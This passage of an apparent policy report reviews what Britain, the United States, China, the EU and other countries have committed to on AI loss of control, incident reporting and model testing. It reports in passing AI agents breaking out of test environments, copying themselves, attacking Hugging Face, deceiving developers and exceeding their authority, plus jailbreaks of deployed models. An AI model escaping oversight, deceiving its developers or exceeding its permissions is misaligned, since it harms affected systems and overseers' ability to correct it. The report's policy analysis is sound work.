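Timing is also a problem, because the leaders' summit is not until November 2027 and Burnham himself told the committee that the world could not wait that long. AISI's research once found that the length of cyber tasks AI can do alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and ITPro reports that the strongest models since then have improved even faster. If the length doubled every five months, AI could do tasks more than five times as long by the time the leaders met.

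Burnham therefore promised some earlier steps. AISI will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and other countries will be able to draw on its expertise. Narayan had prepared for this in a speech in October, when AISI published its first view of where technical standards most needed work. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes that publication as guidance on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate frontier models. Burnham also spoke to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind. Hassabis endorsed the idea of a global pact, but no one has drafted one yet, so his endorsement doesn't commit the company to anything.

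Burnham's most definite domestic promises were about cyber defence. A cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions had forced services offline the week before, and he ordered an urgent investigation, a review of lessons for the rest of government, and a rapid review of every department's defences. He said there was evidence that AI had assisted the attack, and that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. An attack of this kind is probably misuse, with people in control of the tools, though the investigation had not finished.

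The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill does not clearly cover attacks like this one. The government promised to amend it, but the amendment would only commit the government to reviewing whether the new rules should apply to its own services. Ministers had said seven weeks earlier that they would explore the question of loss of control, but the announcement contains no amendment on it.

### Where the commitments stand

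The table lists the main commitments as of early December 2026. "Not named" means the announcement identifies no specific minister, official or body as responsible for the commitment.

| Task | Commitment | Owner | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipate | Test the most capable models | AISI | Continuous | Under way, but developers can refuse access |
| Anticipate | Look at how to identify and report near misses | Not named | None | Details still to be worked out with parliamentarians, experts and operators |
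| Anticipate | Publish draft standards for monitoring, openness and risk management | AISI | Before the G20 meeting in Miami | In preparation; voluntary |
| Anticipate | Support AI verification | Not named | Details "in the coming months" from October 2026 | Promised, without a sum of money |
| Prepare | Look at how to respond to incidents involving AI agents | NCSC and AISI | None | Under way |
| Prepare | Review every department's cyber defences | Cabinet Secretary, the most senior civil servant | None, but "rapid" | Requested on 30 November 2026 |
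| Prepare | Set up an AI Cabinet Committee | Prime minister | None | Announced on 30 November 2026 |
| Defend | Use frontier AI to strengthen government cyber defences | Not named | None | Two pilots done; expansion promised |
| Defend | Explore strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill against AI risks, including loss of control | Not named | None | No such amendment in the November announcement |
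| Defend | Publish a National Cyber Action Plan | Not named | 9 December 2026 | Due |
| Defend | Introduce binding regulation for the companies with the most powerful models | The Labour government | None | Promised in 2024; not among the measures of October or November 2026 |
| All three | Agree the Manchester Compact | Prime minister | During the 2027 G20 presidency; leaders meet in November | Four guardrails published |

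## What has the United States committed to?

The United States could order developers to give the access that Britain has to request, because most of the companies with the most capable models are American. So far the federal government has mostly requested it too. Its published plans cover cyberattacks and staying ahead of rivals at length, but loss of control only briefly. Its clearest promise to test for dangers of that kind is no longer in force.

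### The 2024 memorandum and the Action Plan

The Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (24 October 2024) committed the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, to pursue tests of at least two frontier models before their release. It had 180 days to do so. The testers had to find out, among other things, whether a model could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior", and whether it could automate the development of other models that could.

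The promise had a specific action, a responsible body and a deadline of 22 April 2025. Most of the British promises lack at least one of these. The institute also had to report its findings to the president within 270 days and every year after that, and to assess whether its own methods were good enough. But it could test only the models that companies agreed to share, and two poor tests would have met the target. It also had to write guidance for developers on topics including weapons, hacking and impersonation, but none of the required topics dealt specifically with a model acting on its own.

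President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, but he left the memorandum in force until June 2026. In the meantime he published the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan says that nobody fully understands how frontier models work, which makes them hard to rely on in defence. It therefore recommends that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead a research programme on interpretability (working out why a model does what it does), control and robustness. The aim is to let the armed forces use AI more, but the research could also help keep AI systems under control.

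The Action Plan also has a short section on AI incidents. CISA, the civilian cyber agency, would add AI to its standard instructions for handling cyberattacks, and security officers would consult CAISI. Government and industry would develop standards and portable equipment for incident response teams. In the earlier hospital example, such a team could help the supplier find the agent. The recommendations don't specify who could order a developer or cloud company to freeze the agent.

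These recommendations have lead agencies but no deadlines. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) reviewed progress on all 103 of the plan's recommendations as of the end of August 2026. It counted seven as complete, 54 as partly implemented and nine as in progress, and could not verify the other 33 from public information. Agencies had done best where they only had to publish something, much as in Britain after 2021. CAISI, for example, had published evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and a preliminary assessment with AISI of the hacking abilities of a third, Kimi K3. The public record did not show how agencies had used the results.

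### The order of 2 June 2026

Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May 2026 but called it off, saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China and everyone else (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). He signed a revised order 12 days later. It asked for a month's access to advanced models before publication, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

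The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a process that works like this:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and set a threshold for the most dangerous ones.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building meets the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and protects secret government networks, decides whether it is a "covered frontier model".
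3. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as power companies can use the model to strengthen their defences early.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be some time before the public does, so the government could see a model more than 30 days before its public release. But the 30 days are a maximum, and a developer could give the government two days' access, or none, without breaking any rule. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

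The order never mentions loss of control, and its main weakness on that risk is that the threshold depends entirely on hacking ability. A model that was very good at deceiving its developer but only average at hacking would not meet it. The tests may still identify some of the models that pose a loss-of-control risk, because a model that hacks well probably has some of the skills it would need to escape. But unlike AISI's simulations with GPT-6 Astra, they would not show what a model does without being told to.

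The table compares the order with the testing that Biden had asked for.

| | October 2024 memorandum | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads | The Commerce Department's testing institute | The NSA director decides which models count |
| Main dangers | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons, autonomous malicious behaviour, models that build other dangerous models | Hacking |
| When testing happens | Before public release | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
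| First deadline | Pursue tests of two models by 22 April 2025 | Benchmarks and a voluntary framework by 1 August 2026 |
| Who hears the results | The developer, the national security adviser and other agencies, with a yearly report to the president | Developers, where appropriate |
| Can a developer refuse? | Yes | Yes |

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could leave gaps if a major developer stays out, if the criteria are too narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. If six developers each independently have a 90% chance of taking part, the chance that all six do is about 53%, and one that stays out may have the most dangerous model. The order also relies on existing budgets. For example, it creates a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, but the Treasury had not specifically requested money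 to run it in 2027.

Classifying the tests makes sense because published tests would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. It is harder to see why the rules for taking part should be secret. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish the framework, which was still not public more than five weeks after the deadline. Without it, outsiders cannot tell what a developer has agreed to or whether the government has kept its side of the agreement.

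### A memorandum for the security agencies

Three days after the order, Trump replaced Biden's memorandum with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is mainly about getting AI into military and intelligence work faster. It requires agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and correct them when necessary. This is close to the opposite of loss of control as the EU's Code of Practice defines it. The requirement covers only AI that the security agencies use, so it would not apply to an AI agent that escaped from a private developer.

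Several of the tasks would help in an emergency. By 3 October 2026, officials had to write a joint strategy for managing AI risks, submit standard methods for testing AI systems, and start work on a reserve of outside experts. Rosen and Covino had proposed a similar reserve a month earlier. The memorandum names the officials responsible for these tasks, but three of them share the risk strategy and have to coordinate with three more departments. It only requires officials to "initiate efforts to establish" the reserve. It also defines "AI incident response", including the response to accidental malfunctions, but never uses the term again in its public text, though a classified annex may.

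One provision could make containment harder. It requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. Commanders understandably don't want a supplier to be able to switch off a system in the middle of a battle. But in the hospital example, the quickest way to stop the agent was for its developer to freeze it. If a military agent misbehaved, its developer might be unable to do that. The armed forces would then need their own way to stop the agent, and someone on duty who knew when to use it.

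### Two models withdrawn for 18 days

The government's strongest action of the year, a temporary export control, was in neither document. In June 2026, according to the Wilson Center, partners of Anthropic reported jailbreaks, which are ways to get around a model's safeguards. The administration responded by limiting access to the company's Mythos and Fable models for people who were not "US persons". Anthropic then withdrew both models for 18 days.

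An order to deny foreigners access to AI models can easily affect everyone. Many non-US persons live in the United States, and some work for American companies, so a developer that cannot check every user's status can be sure of complying only by blocking all users. American companies that were using the models to find flaws in their own software would have lost access, as would any foreign hackers.

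Officials in this case feared misuse, but they would also need to restrict a dangerous model quickly in a loss of control. They could do so in stages, asking the developer first to block the particular jailbreak, then to turn off the model's hacking functions, then to limit access to customers the developer has vetted, and ordering a full withdrawal only if all that failed. The June order offered voluntary cooperation and the export control amounted in practice to a ban, but the published documents set out no steps in between.

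A calculation with invented figures shows how much a smaller first step could save. Suppose withdrawing the models costs customers $10 million a day, or $180 million over 18 days. Turning off only the hacking functions costs $1 million a day, and engineers have an 80% chance of fixing the jailbreak within three days. If officials try this first and order the full withdrawal only if it fails, the expected cost is $3 million plus 20% of $180 million, or $39 million instead of $180 million. During those three days, someone might still get around the restriction. Officials could accept that risk for a jailbreak, but probably not for an agent that was already copying itself.

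The case shows that the US government can act against a model without waiting for a new law, which British ministers may not be able to do. But export controls determine who may have access to a technology, so they would do little about an agent running out of control in an American data centre, where there may be no foreigner involved.

The suspension may also have made the voluntary scheme less attractive. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the suspension affects companies' willingness to comply. Developers have a reason not to offer early access to a model if they expect it to lead to a ban.

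### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team and then an outside auditor will check that these controls work, and an independent board committee will receive the reports.

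The promise about hacking describes the summer's incidents almost exactly. It is the plainest statement on the subject in any of these documents, but it commits the companies, not the government. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common auditor or agreed way of testing. The accord also sets no date for any of the four measures. The audit reports go to the board, so officials might never hear that a company's controls had failed. The signatories do accept that turning these steps into law may make sense later.

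On the same day, Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days, by 28 November. The new term could be confused with the superintelligence that campaigners want to ban. If it also covers office chatbots, American officials will need another term for the systems that most need limits, including in their new dialogue with China.

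Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, with senior officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that it will review how agencies learn of AI breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other failures, and recommend better ways to respond, including ways to use existing powers. Its first report is due within 120 days, around the start of February 2027.

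The most important item may be the Force's task of examining whether AI companies should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* attributes this task to the Force's reported charter. Such a duty could have brought officials into the Hugging Face case sooner, provided it also covered attacks by a company's own agents. Clayton's other task, as quoted in Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*, is to plan responses to "SI-enabled threats", a phrase that fits a person using AI as a weapon better than an AI system acting by itself.

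The newest federal document is also about misuse. On 5 November, the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force, which will coordinate investigations and deal with Clayton's group. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes the task force's founding memorandum on foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies that break the law. Prosecutors may find it hard to identify a defendant when nobody told the agent to attack.

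### State laws and bills in Congress

The binding American duties on loss of control come from the states. California's Senate Bill 53, in effect since January 2026, requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also send the office regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The federal government has only requested this information.

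However, the definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI could have argued that it did not have to report the attack. The 15-day limit is also far too long for an escaped agent.

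New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois Senate Bill 315 also addresses incident reporting. If a model escapes, its developer may therefore have to report the incident to several states under different definitions, but no federal official has a legal right to be told.

The administration objects to this patchwork. Under a December 2025 order, officials identify state AI laws to challenge and consider those laws when awarding federal grants. A month later, the Justice Department set up a team of lawyers to contest such laws in court. The new task force is taking over that team's work. In March, the White House (2026) asked Congress to override state AI laws with a national standard, without creating a new regulator. According to the Wilson Center, states would keep their powers over matters such as child protection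 and zoning.

A single federal duty to report a loss of control would probably be better than several state ones, because federal officials can call a foreign government or check intelligence reports, which California's emergency office generally cannot do. But if Congress overrides the state laws before it creates a federal duty, developers may have no duty under US law to report a loss of control.

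The proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would go furthest. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying a system, or pay at least $1 million a day. The programme would explicitly cover loss-of-control scenarios. The bill defines these broadly enough to include a system that disobeys its instructions, so the department would need its own threshold to separate national security risks from ordinary chatbot faults.

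A milder option for Congress is the discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would provide for transparency, risk assessment and security testing for frontier models, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### The testing centre's budget

Any of these duties would need staff to read the reports and test the models. Congress allowed CAISI's predecessor up to $10 million for 2024. The year before, Britain had launched AISI's predecessor with more than ten times as much, £100 million, though this was start-up money rather than a yearly budget. Rosen and Covino, along with IFP, want CAISI to get $84 million a year, which would narrow the gap.

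The June order gives the deciding role on frontier models to the NSA, which has secure computers and many skilled hackers, so the new cyber tests depend less on CAISI's budget. That budget matters more for loss of control, because the order assigns no one else to find out whether a model deceives its developer or resists shutdown. CAISI's parent agency already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release, but these did not cover every frontier developer or require the results to be public.

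### Light rules and the charge of improvisation

The administration argues that heavy regulation would itself endanger the country. The White House calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". Clayton argues that not being first increases the risks, particularly from adversaries, and that being first makes the government better able to deal with them. The Action Plan adds that American models are ahead of the rest, so adversaries' models will probably pose the same dangers later. Testing the American models early gives officials time to prepare. Trump's order also gave agencies only 60 days to design a voluntary scheme, and a bill in Congress would almost certainly take longer.

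This argument is reasonable for dangers from a hostile state but weaker for loss of control, where a lead helps only if American developers use it to be careful. Neither the order nor the accord requires them to. Clayton expects the rules to develop through dialogue, and points to risk management at the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Both can demand records and impose penalties, so his examples support legal powers more than voluntary promises.

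Critics say the administration is making its policy up as it goes along. Lawmakers called the strategy "ad-hoc" in August. That spring and summer, Trump had abandoned an order on the day he was due to sign it, and the final version had ruled out compulsory licensing in the same month that an export control took two models off the market. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the new Force lacks a durable strategy backed by Congress. A contributor to CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* writes that "codification turns a posture into a clear, credible commitment". Biden's memorandum supports both points, since a new president could cancel it with a single sentence.

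Improvising has some advantages when the technology changes every few months, and a detailed law from 2024 might already be out of date. But it is better to find out which powers exist before an emergency than during one. The Force can deal with much of this in its February report by naming the official a developer should call about an escaped agent and listing what that official may order short of a ban.

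## What have China, the European Union and other countries committed to?

The Chinese government has written more about loss of control than the US government has, but mostly in non-binding guidance. The European Union imposes binding duties on developers and can enforce them. However, it does not run the hospitals and power networks that would have to cope with an escaped AI system, so its member states still need their own plans.

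### China's safety framework

China's main text is the AI Safety Governance Framework. A standards committee, TC260, writes it under the guidance of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and has published a new version every September since 2024. The first version already covered AI that obtains resources, copies itself and seeks power, according to Digi24's *Cum se pregătește China pentru riscul ca inteligența artificială să scape*, which relays a Reuters report. Version 2.0 has stronger wording, and says a sudden leap in intelligence could lead to "risks of vying with humanity for control", as quoted in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025).

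Version 2.0, of September 2025, also made preventing loss of control a principle of governance. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes an appendix that calls for human control at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision. The suggested countermeasures include "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. These are much like the breakers Gruetzemacher proposes and, like the American plans, they raise the question of who may order a company to use them.

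The Chinese term for loss of control, *shikong*, is used loosely. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of it for AI in Chinese literature. In general use, it can mean that a machine does not work as intended, or that people can no longer manage it. Version 2.0 also applies the term to the spread of knowledge about nuclear and biological weapons, which is a misuse problem. A Chinese official who promises to prevent loss of control may therefore mean something much more ordinary than the strict definition.

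Version 2.0 also grades risks by a system's purpose, its intelligence and how widely people use it. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists five levels, from low to extremely serious. IST's warning levels depend on observed behaviour, whereas a regulator could act on the Chinese grades before anything went wrong, for example by requiring a manual fallback for every system graded "major" or above. The framework leaves such rules to each industry's regulators.

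### Version 3.0 and AI agents

TC260 published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026 (新华网, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026). The biggest change is that AI agents and robots now have their own headings, according to a South Korean commentary, OhmyNews's *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을...*. Under the new guidance, an organisation gives each agent a unique identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person approves its high-risk operations. When the organisation retires an agent, it withdraws the agent's credentials and ends any processes still running. This last step would help in an emergency, where one of the harder tasks is making sure that no part of the agent is still running.

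In China, companies carry the main responsibility for safety, from a product's design to its withdrawal, while government departments write rules and standards and monitor the results. *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), from China's national radio broadcaster 央广网, describes three layers of checking: companies assess themselves, outsiders verify the assessments, and regulators make spot checks. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC centre, admitted that regular professional testing still has gaps, including in tests of safety guardrails and tests for hidden backdoors in open-source components.

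It is hard to tell how much loss of control matters to China compared with the other risks on the list. Version 2.0 covered nearly 30 risks, and version 3.0 includes threats to ideology and supply shortages caused by foreign export controls. Sheehan and Singer point out that controlling politically sensitive content has been the main motive for China's binding AI rules. In September 2026, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, named six AI risks. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* lists them as political subversion, cyberattacks, leaks of secrets, technological monopoly, strain on social governance and changes in warfare. Loss of control is not one of the six, although Chen also called for better monitoring and early warning.

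### From guidance to binding rules

The framework is not binding, but guidance in China can quickly become rules. Four months after the first version, TC260 drafted an outline of the standards needed to implement it, and some of those on labelling AI-generated content are now in force. Sheehan and Singer expected China to take this step much faster than the United States.

China seems to be turning to agents next. On 8 May 2026, the CAC and other departments issued a policy on them, which the legal site Mondaq describes as setting principles and minimum safety requirements. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that the policy names "operational loss of control" as a risk and requires developers to get better at detecting improper behaviour, blocking it and recovering from it. Users are to keep the final decision. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent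 safety, which Brian Tse of the research group Concordia AI says would be the first in the world. If regulators can use the standard to pass or fail companies, it will be a firmer commitment than anything in the framework.

The summer's incidents have clearly had an effect in China. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, urged particular vigilance over frontier models that break out of test environments and attack real systems. The problem affects Chinese models as well as American ones. Digi24 reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a secured test environment at Britain's AISI in August.

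China's existing rules for AI companies are poorly suited to addressing loss of control. Since 2023, companies have had to register public-facing generative AI services that could influence public opinion, and pass a security assessment before release. A model that a company uses only internally would not need this assessment. An amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect on 1 January 2026 according to Inside Privacy's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime*, added provisions on AI risk monitoring. But Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, judge that Chinese rules still mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems.

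They recommend that regulators legally require frontier developers to state in advance which dangerous capabilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a voluntary framework of this kind, with "yellow lines" that call for extra safeguards and "red lines" that can stop development or release, including for loss of control. Seventeen Chinese companies had promised in December 2024 to test their models throughout their use, but a promise to test does not commit a company to any particular action after a bad result.

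Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, which makes these lines harder to enforce after release. But open weights can also help in an emergency. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to analyse the July break-in because American models with tighter access were less useful for the forensic work.

### China's emergency plan

In February 2025, the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council jointly issued a national emergency plan that includes AI. According to Chinascope's *The CCP Published “National Emergency Response Plan for Sudden Incidents”*, the plan covers the central leadership's response to major emergencies and guides the rest of the country. Zhang and colleagues found that it lists "artificial intelligence security" as an area to monitor, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases. Britain's risk register, by contrast, treats AI as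 a chronic risk.

The listing connects AI to China's existing emergency system. Chinese law divides emergency management into prevention, monitoring and warning, response, and recovery, and the authorities have used this sequence for earthquakes and epidemics. Two months after the listing, President Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should build monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. But the listing does not establish who would trace an escaped agent or which data centres an official could close.

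TC260's emergency guide of September 2025 is more practical. It asks companies that provide generative AI services to prepare for incidents, monitor continuously, act quickly and review what they did. It has ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) lists content breaches, data leaks and cyberattacks among the categories, and Zhang and colleagues add tampering with models. The remaining categories could include loss of control, but the severity ranking suits it badly because it depends partly on how important the service is and how much business the company loses. An agent that had copied itself to rented computers but damaged nothing might rank low.

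China's clearest AI policy deadline is for adoption. The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) reports a target of integrating AI into 90% of the economy by 2030. Deadlines for preparing for loss of control are much harder to find. They might be expected in the State Council's plan to modernise emergency response by 2030, which Xinhua's *China issues plan to advance emergency response system modernization during 2026-2030* (2026) introduces as a plan for workplace safety and disaster relief. A shutdown will become harder to order as more hospitals and power companies adopt AI before their fallbacks are ready.

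### The European Union's duties on developers

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks and to report serious incidents. The Code of Practice of July 2025 is one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but developers that refuse, as Meta did, still have to show that they meet the Act's requirements.

The Code lists loss of control as one of four risks that need special attention, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. According to Zhang and colleagues, a developer must write a safety framework before putting a model on the market, sorting risks into tiers by measurable capabilities. At least one tier must lie beyond what current models can do, and the developer must estimate when its models will reach that tier. For example, a lower tier might cover models that can rent computing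 power, and a higher tier models that can also copy themselves and keep their access. The estimate would give officials some notice of when to expect the higher tier.

The developer also sets trigger points for extra tests, such as an amount of training or a rise in the number of users. This comes close to a triggered commitment, but the developer writes the tiers, picks the trigger points and is the first to judge whether its model has reached them.

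Reporting deadlines depend on the harm. A developer has two days to report that its model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own weights to an outside system. Other harms have longer deadlines. A report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so developers have one less reason to withhold it.

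The reporting period starts only when the developer learns that its model was involved. Under a five-day rule, OpenAI would have had until 25 July, 12 days after the Hugging Face attack ended, to report it.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through outside experts, and ask a developer to reduce a serious risk or take a model off the European market. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

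The Commission thus has a legal right to examine models, which AISI lacks. This right matters most in the months before an emergency, when inspectors can still find weak safeguards and make the company fix them. During an emergency, the power to withdraw a model is less useful, because taking it off the European market does not stop a copy running on a server in Texas. The duties also apply mainly to models that reach the market, so the Commission may find it harder to examine a model that a company keeps for its own research.

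### What the member states have to do themselves

Under the EU's treaties, each member state remains responsible for its own national security. The AI Act does not cover systems that governments use only for defence or national security. If a French military AI agent escaped human control, the Commission could not use the Act to make the armed forces shut it down.

Member states also have to handle the effects of an incident. In the hospital example, the Commission might press the developer for information, but the national health ministry would tell hospitals to disconnect, and a national minister would need the power to give orders to cloud companies. Developers report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, and to national authorities only where appropriate. A national duty officer could therefore hear of an escape second-hand. A member state's plan should name the official who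 receives these warnings at night.

Officials in Shamir and colleagues' exercises had to rely on the developer to judge a model's risks. The Commission's new right to evaluate models could reduce that reliance if its staff share their findings quickly enough.

### Australia

In September 2025, Australia had no body responsible for the risks of general-purpose AI, according to The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025). The medicines regulator could deal with AI in medical devices and the aviation regulator with AI in aircraft, but no regulator was responsible for an agent that could work in any sector.

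The article reports a survey in which 64 experts in AI and governance assessed five threats using the method of Britain's national risk assessment. They gave loss of control a 10–20% chance of causing at least moderate harm in Australia within five years, or roughly 2–4% a year. Moderate harm meant more than nine deaths or more than $20 million in costs. The $20 million figure is far below the $1.4 billion threshold that Stix and colleagues use. Depending on the threat, 78–93% of the experts rated the government's measures inadequate.

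The survey treated an agent that exceeds its authority as a separate threat from loss of control. The Medicare incident fits better as a case of an agent exceeding its authority, so it would not have counted towards the 10–20%. It did show the gap in responsibility, because three months passed before OpenAI told the authorities.

By then Australia had taken up one of The Strategist's suggestions, announcing in November 2025 an AI Safety Institute to test models and monitor new risks. The government's National AI Plan, which followed in December, is mainly about investment, adoption and spreading the benefits of AI. For safety, it relies on existing laws and regulators, supported by the new institute, rather than on the mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI that the government had earlier considered. The institute can advise regulators, but the plan gives it no power to demand a model from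 an American company.

The 18 recommendations of November 2026 that followed the Medicare incident would go further, particularly the one on mandatory reporting of dangerous AI behaviour. They are still recommendations, so the reporting duty is not yet a commitment. An article in The Strategist also proposed extending the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act to all AI infrastructure. When the article was published, the Act covered AI infrastructure only if it served the government or other critical infrastructure. The extension might be the quickest route to emergency powers, because it would amend an existing law and cover data centres in Australia wherever the developer was based.

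### Canada

Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have let a minister order a company to stop using or offering a high-impact AI system if there was a serious risk of imminent harm. The bill died in January 2025 when Parliament was prorogued. British ministers do not have this emergency power either.

Canada's voluntary code of September 2023 asked developers of advanced generative AI to maintain human oversight and monitor their systems after release. Canada also founded an AI Safety Institute in November 2024, with C$50 million over five years, an average of C$10 million a year, to cover research on every kind of AI risk. The institute sits under the innovation ministry, but the Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister, helped to run the scenario workshop in Ottawa. As in Britain, the experts on the models work in a different part of government from the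 officials responsible for handling an emergency.

The Canadian bill that did not pass would have let a minister order a Canadian hospital supplier to stop using a system, but not order a developer in California to freeze it. A future government that wanted this power could start from the bill's text.

### Japan, South Korea and Singapore

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 relies on cooperation and contains no fines. It set up a headquarters led by the prime minister to take charge of AI policy, and it lets the government investigate harmful cases and advise companies. The basic principles of the Act list crime, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement as examples of harm, but the Act does not mention loss of control. Japan has had an AI Safety Institute, which handles testing, since February 2024.

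South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. According to a commentary in OhmyNews, the Act is organised around ten high-impact fields, such as energy, health care and hiring, and companies had made only about ten requests to confirm whether their systems counted as high-impact. An AI agent that moves from an office network into a power company may not fit any one field. The Act partly covers this gap by requiring developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to manage risks and respond to safety incidents. But the commentary finds no national system for managing agents' identities, permissions and removal, although South Korea's safety institute has been working with Singapore to prepare principles for managing the risks of agents.

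Singapore has guidance that tells organisations how to deploy AI agents responsibly. According to LatticeFlow AI's *IMDA / Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), version 1.5 dates from June 2026 and contains 18 risks and 94 controls. The guidance is a defensive measure that could help keep an incident small. Singapore has also contributed to research through *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which has a section on assessing the risk of loss of control. It sets priorities for scientists but does not commit any government to pay for the work.

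### Promises between governments

In November 2023, governments including those of the United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit. The declaration, as quoted by the House of Lords Library, refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The signatories agreed that they urgently needed to understand such risks better and act on them, but they set no deadline for any particular measure. The summit led to the *International AI Safety Report*, a result of the promise to improve understanding.

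The Seoul Declaration of May 2024 reaffirmed these aims and supported the G7's code of conduct for developers. Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the EU signed the declaration, but China did not. In a separate, more specific ministerial statement at Seoul, 27 countries and the EU recognised that a model able to evade human oversight or copy itself without permission could pose severe risks. They planned to work out thresholds for such risks before the next summit, in Paris.

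That was close to a dated commitment, but it lapsed. The Paris statement of February 2025 dealt mostly with inclusion and sustainability and contained no thresholds. Britain did not sign it. Nobody in particular had been responsible for drafting the thresholds, and the host of the next summit was free to choose other subjects. Burnham's Manchester Compact could fail in the same way after Britain's G20 presidency ends.

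The newest promise is between the United States and China. On 15 September 2026, China's foreign ministry called for safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control" and for the United Nations to take the main role in governing it, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). Ten days later, after Xi met Trump, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the next exchange was due by November. The Chinese statement described the dialogue simply as an AI dialogue.

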